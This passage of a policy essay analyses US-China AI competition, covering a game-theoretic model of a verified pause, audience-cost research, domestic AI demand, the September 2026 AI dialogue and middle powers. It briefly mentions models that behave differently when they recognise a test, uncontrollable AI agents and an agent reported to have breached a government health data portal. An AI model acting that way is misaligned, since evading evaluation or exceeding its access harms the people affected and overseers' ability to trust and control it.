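Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. As in Gan's model of laboratories, quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme's speed doubles with each year it waits to start. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the beginning to 5.74 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

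Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, because the cheater's expected score is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly the 2.5 it would get by complying.

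A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach that 32 percent chance of detection. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month during a breakout, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when m times w is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between complying and racing. So m can't exceed about 0.056, and the window must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

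| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of complying after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would still pay for monitoring rather than race at month 18, but not at month 24. The catch-up time reaches the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer keep the agreement voluntarily.

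If the follower also promised to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the rest of the pause is then no longer than the time the follower needs to catch up, not because the agreement collapses. Doubling the cost would raise the critical window to 13.79 months, more than the 12 available on the first day, and so rule out cooperation from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

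A 32 percent chance of discovery is a modest requirement, which three independent methods would meet if each had a 12 percent chance of noticing in time. But it only makes cheating a bad bet, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, even a 50 percent chance of discovery would impose a burden of 1.56 on the first day, slightly more than either country would accept. A cautious defence ministry might therefore refuse an agreement that is workable in the model.

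### How far to trust the dates

The points that each country assigns to the outcomes are invented, as Gan says, and stay fixed throughout the pause. The dates depend heavily on them. Gan also tries the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race started at the beginning of the pause would end in disaster 80 percent of the time. A leader who believed that would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be believable. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the pause has too little value to justify the monitoring, and the agreement lasts three days.

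The follower's weakness matters as much. In the main case, its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. For China, with about a sixteenth of America's computing power, the figure would be about 25 percent if both countries used their chips equally well. In Gan's closest case to that, the follower is at 27 percent and the agreement lasts only until month 8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement could begin. Devaluing frontier AI by sharing chips would therefore shrink the winner's advantage, W, but also give each side less time to answer a breakout.

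Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the main case, a leader that paused for all 36 months while the follower cheated from the start would still finish first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for instance to launch a cyberattack.

The model also includes only the resources that monitoring consumes. Coe and Vaynman assume the opposite, that the inspectors' budget is negligible and the exposure of secrets is what matters. Monitoring data centres would probably both consume resources and expose secrets. If the risk of exposure were equivalent to a rise of about 75 percent in either government's monitoring costs, Gan's agreement would fail on the first day. A bigger inspection budget wouldn't help, since more inspectors would see more secrets. The model also omits false alarms, although one could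 restart a race between two countries that had both complied.

### What carries over to milder measures

Devaluation lets research continue, so Gan's dates don't apply to it directly, but the comparison behind them does. A promise is reassuring if breaking it would take longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. A rule that humans must approve drone strikes offers little reassurance, because an operator can change the software in minutes. Converting a weapons plant offers much more. A state that hardens its own networks or hides its own missiles doesn't have to rely on a promise, because its rival can't reverse those steps.

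Devaluation would also make a pause easier to maintain. In Gan's formulas, each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at another 4, the gap between winning and losing. The table shows what happens if other measures lower that 4 and everything else stays the same.

| Extra value of control | Breaking out unanswered, or complying | Answering a breakout, or staying paused | Result |
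|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 or 2.5 | 1.0 or 0.6 | Agreement can last to month 18.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 or 2.05 | 0.7 or 0.6 | Agreement can last to about month 30 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 or 1.83 | 0.55 or 0.6 | Monitoring can't deter a breakout |
| 1.5 | 1.2 or 1.38 | 0.25 or 0.6 | Neither country wants to break out |

Lowering the value of control by a quarter extends the agreement by more than matched safety research does. A slightly larger reduction backfires because, at 2.5, control is still worth cheating for, but a country that discovers the cheating no longer thinks a dangerous race is worthwhile. Only a still larger reduction removes the temptation to cheat. The exact thresholds mean little because the inputs are invented, but lowering the value of control only partway could weaken the threat of a race that deters cheating during a pause.

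### The right to leave

A government may accept a limit only because it can leave. Suppose it would gain 10 points from a limit if no third country races ahead, but would lose 100 if one does and it has to stay bound. If it sees a 20 percent chance of that happening, the limit has an expected value of 8 − 20, or −12 points, and the government refuses. A right to leave that cuts the possible loss to 20 points would raise the expected value to 8 − 4, or 4 points, and the government would sign.

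The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in 2001 that states unsure how an agreement will turn out often prefer one they can renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995. It lets a member leave with three months' notice. A withdrawal clause like this gives a government that changes its mind an alternative to cheating, and its rivals learn of the decision before the limit stops applying to it.

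Short agreements can reduce the need for inspection. In Gan's main case, the follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, so it couldn't do so during an 11-month pause even without inspections. But before renewing the pause, the two countries would have to check that neither had made secret progress, which would require inspections. Each renewal would also have to be shorter as computing power grew.

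An exit clause is much more dangerous in a promise not to exploit an AI lead than in a pause. A laggard could reasonably accept one in a pause while it was still able to respond. But the leader would be most tempted to abandon a promise not to exploit its lead once it had a decisive strategic advantage, when six months' notice would no longer help the laggard. Before trusting a leader with that advantage, the laggard would want something the leader couldn't take back, such as published weights or chips on the laggard's soil.

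## How different governments would receive a reduction

A rival's trust in a step like publishing weights or depositing chips abroad also depends on who takes it and who is watching. An American president answers to voters, courts and Congress, and may be out of office in four years. Xi Jinping answers in private to a much smaller group and has no fixed date for leaving office. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about which kind of leader can make more believable promises.

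### Who punishes a broken promise

James Fearon's classic argument, from a 1994 article, is that a leader who publicly threatens force and then backs down incurs audience costs, and in a democracy the audience can vote him out. Democratic leaders therefore have more to lose by bluffing, so rivals should take their threats more seriously.

Michael Tomz tested part of this in 2007 in a survey experiment with more than a thousand American adults. They all read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

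Autocrats can also face punishment at home for backing down from a threat. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials in a one-party state may be able to remove a leader, and that his threats are more credible if foreigners know this. She measured how often the targets of military threats or shows of force responded in kind in disputes after the Second World War, and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. The leaders whose threats were less credible were mainly those who controlled the army and the party so personally that nobody around them could punish them.

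China has moved towards that kind of rule. It abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in October 2025 it announced that it had expelled nine senior officers from the Communist Party, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. If Weeks is right, a promise from Xi about AI probably carries lower audience costs than the same promise from his predecessors would have.

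Chinese leaders' statements affect how the public judges their restraint. In two survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, and approved more of restraint when the government justified it by pointing to future success. This complicates devaluation, because the easiest way for Beijing to defend restraint at home may be to say that China will prevail later, which would not reassure Washington.

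The theory has serious critics. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs affected how they ended. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that many disputes in the standard data contain no explicit threat. When they looked only at demands backed by threats, they found that democracies were no more successful than other states.

Almost all this research concerns threats, whereas devaluation usually involves a promise to hold back. In a 2015 survey experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues, Americans punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, but less than one who made an empty threat. That fits Patell and Guest's doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The democratic advantage is probably small for pledges of restraint, if it exists at all.

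### Open debate, elections and secrecy

Domestic opposition may make a democracy's pledges more credible. Kenneth Schultz has argued that opposition parties have their own sources of information and a motive to expose a government's bluff, so foreigners can learn more from their support than from the government's statement alone. An American pledge about AI would therefore be more credible if leading members of the opposition party endorsed it, especially since they might form the next government.

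Open debate can also give a rival reason to doubt that a promise will last. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating the nuclear deal with Iran, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved. Donald Trump withdrew from the deal three years later.

Elections do not necessarily make democracies unreliable. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that autocracies became more likely to break their commitments when a new leader depended on different social groups from his predecessor, but democracies did not. However, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to join a war on an ally's side. The legal form of the promise may matter more than the type of government. The ABM Treaty, which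 the Senate approved, outlasted six presidents. President Obama made the Iran deal without Senate approval, and his successor withdrew from it.

A one-party state avoids the uncertainty of elections, but outsiders can't follow the arguments behind its decisions. It can also say one thing and do another on a huge scale, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Official silence doesn't always mean disagreement, though. On 24 September 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that Beijing had agreed to an AI hotline, which Bessent had already announced. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred him to earlier announcements and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later the ministry published the agreement. Compared with that delay, China's longer silence about the Shenzhen understanding on human control looks more significant.

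The type of government also affects how others receive the same behaviour. In 2013 Tomz and Weeks published surveys in which British and American respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons. If the country was a democracy, support for attacking its facilities was 13 percentage points lower among the British and 11 points lower among the Americans. Mark Bell and Kai Quek later found that people in China were also more reluctant to use force against democracies. These publics might therefore give an American reduction more benefit of the doubt than a Chinese one. But the surveys asked about military force rather than AI, and the Chinese officials who would judge an American promise may not think as the public does.

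### AI as a tool for ruling at home

Some of a government's demand for AI has nothing to do with foreign rivals. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with reports of local unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest.

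Political control and a stronger AI industry reinforced each other. The technology seemed to help the authorities limit unrest. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but Beraja and colleagues found that similarly good weather led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. Suppliers produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers.

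Lowering AI's value against foreign rivals would not reduce the demand for it in domestic policing. Even if the United States convinced Beijing that it would never use AI against China, a Chinese police chief worried about protests would still want AI surveillance cameras.

But China doesn't need to be first to meet this demand. A camera in Chengdu recognises a face equally well whether American models are ahead or behind, so this use adds to the total value of AI but little to the winner's advantage, W. Facial recognition is also a narrow technology, and the contracts predate modern chatbots. The findings are good evidence that Chinese authorities want AI for control, but weak evidence that they need frontier AI for it.

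Later work suggests that the demand is spreading to other countries and other kinds of AI. In a second study, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly during unrest. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, that had used its models to help develop a tool to monitor social media for protests. Language models are well suited to sorting millions of posts, although a model several months behind the frontier would probably be good enough.

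Domestic control matters to the contest in two other ways. First, Chinese leaders may fear that a rival's AI could get around their censorship or organise opposition. That fear depends on who is ahead, so an American promise to respect sovereignty would ease it if Beijing believed the promise. Second, inspectors checking what Chinese data centres were running would have to look at the surveillance systems the party most wants to keep secret.

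Censorship can also slow AI down. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which adds a test that American developers don't face.

### Growth and investors

In the United States, much of the demand comes from companies and their investors. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4 percent of the economy. He added that without the AI boom, other spending would probably have made up part of that growth. A president who wants growth before the next election has a reason to resist anything that might interrupt this investment, even if the country feels safe.

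Unlike police cameras, commercial AI is worth much more to the company with the best model, because that company can charge more, attract better staff and raise money more easily. Reassurance from Beijing would not change that, but low-priced competitors might. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, expects stronger competition to "transfer the gains of AI to the users", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If a free Chinese model does most of what an American company sells, leading brings in less money. Shareholders would not welcome price cuts, but these may lower the commercial W more than any agreement between governments.

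The two systems differ only in part. Chinese companies also seek profits, and democracies also buy AI for policing. In April 2025 the US immigration service gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for a system to help find and deport people.

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American terms come from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese terms come from the foreign ministry, as China Daily summarised them.

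| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence" in their own statements, though the foreign ministry had earlier said it respected the American choice, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

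Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent has mentioned further steps, such as procedures for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control or terrorists who gain cyber or biological weapons.

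The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and its first session had taken place by late September, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement puts the dialogue under senior officials who meet often, but the next trade dispute could also disrupt it. China has cut off safety talks before. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled three sets of military talks and did not agree to resume them for more than a year.

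On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether China had given up its broader approach to AI governance for the narrower American one. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Both positions suit Beijing, since it can seek support at the UN from the many countries that resent American dominance in AI.

The September agreement doesn't lower what either side expects to gain from a lead. Its main use would be to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated operation, and that AI leaves less time to find out. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she suggests that the two countries practise such scenarios together or in parallel. She also says that where trust is low, officials interpret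 even precautions as strategic moves, a point that applies to every measure of this kind.

Outside analysts expect modest results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to pass a report on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, at an event covered by China Daily, wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework, because he thought the two sides disagreed too much about the risks and had too little data.

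### Neither side has offered to slow down

On the day China published its account of the September agreement, Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most published estimates, and said a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to others. Unless he changes his mind, that position rules out joint laboratories and shared models while he is president.

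Trump may not have given AI much thought. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relied on the Russian state broadcaster RT, he said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed its new name. RT is a weak source for this, but the agreement is short, which is consistent with that account.

Bessent was more careful in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also said their interests would not always coincide. The quoted remarks include no promise to slow development or share technology. In his interview after the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military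 Situations* (2026), so Chinese officials heard about a shared limit and a new restriction from him on the same day.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* put that caution first. His opposition to global regulation is compatible with his call for careful management if he means that each country should manage the dangers itself.

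China's published terms contain no slowdown either. Xi wants wider access to AI, which a country that is behind has good reason to favour over a freeze. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

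China has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, The Korea Times reported. A common limit on AI at today's levels would preserve America's large lead in computing power, so Beijing would probably object on the same grounds. It would have much less reason to object if Washington reduced its own advantage first.

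China's response would also depend on whether it thinks it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can, according to VOA. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates, which China Daily relayed, would encourage that belief, since they show the gap in test scores shrinking from 15 percent in early 2026 to 3 percent in October. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that expects to overtake the leader has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it second.

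### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or public signs that Beijing is trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race. Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors believe the story, but that others, including technology companies, have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

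Chinese policy documents give this view some support. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would probably not make adoption its main target.

There is also evidence on the other side. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said artificial superintelligence was his company's ultimate aim, and the founder of DeepSeek has long said he is working towards AGI. Some of the controls Rendall and colleagues look for may also be appearing. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs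 and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

This evidence doesn't settle what Chinese leaders intend. Company ambitions aren't state policy, and a secret programme would leave few public signs. China's chip shortage also makes it harder to tell whether the country is unable to race or doesn't want to. The public evidence better fits a government that wants to stay close to the frontier and spread AI through its economy than one that is putting everything into being first. That approach could change quickly if chips became plentiful or Chinese leaders decided that being second was dangerous.

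American behaviour sends conflicting signals. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the government later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington hasn't raced consistently. It has since tightened the rules again.

If China isn't yet racing, an American reduction needs to achieve less, because it only has to avoid starting a race. The obstacle would then be officials in Washington who are convinced that China is racing. They would see little point in an American concession and would suspect a trick behind any Chinese one.

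### Russia and countries without a frontier laboratory

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Russia now lags in AI. In November 2025 he called dependence on foreign AI models unacceptable and ordered a national effort to develop Russian ones. He had earlier told his government to cooperate with China on AI.

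Russia has no realistic chance of winning, so it would gain from a smaller W without giving anything up. Its main protection is its nuclear arsenal, so it would probably care more about whether Washington limited missile defence and submarine tracking than about whether American companies published their models. Even if it felt safe from a disarming strike, Russia would still want capable models, but it could download Chinese ones.

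Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a frontier laboratory might not welcome a deal between the two leaders. In the earlier invented example, a sharing agreement raises the second state's gain from 20 points to 90. A third country that gets 5 points either way would go from 15 points behind the second state to 85 points behind. The two leaders might also start to set terms together instead of competing for its business.

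Smaller countries already have this worry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen unnerved those that fear the three men want to divide the world into spheres of influence. The new incident channel is also bilateral, although accidents can involve other countries. Australia has no place in the channel, yet it reported in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

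A middle power that rents American models can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June. One that downloads Chinese models can keep using them but depends on Chinese companies for the next version. Several governments are trying to avoid both kinds of dependence. India approved about $1.25 billion for its own AI programme in 2024. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant powers and the giant cloud companies.

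Such programmes won't close the gap soon, but some middle powers have influence through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could help enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing, or offer to hold deposited chips as a neutral party might. They could also refuse to cooperate with a deal that reassured the two leading countries at everyone else's expense.
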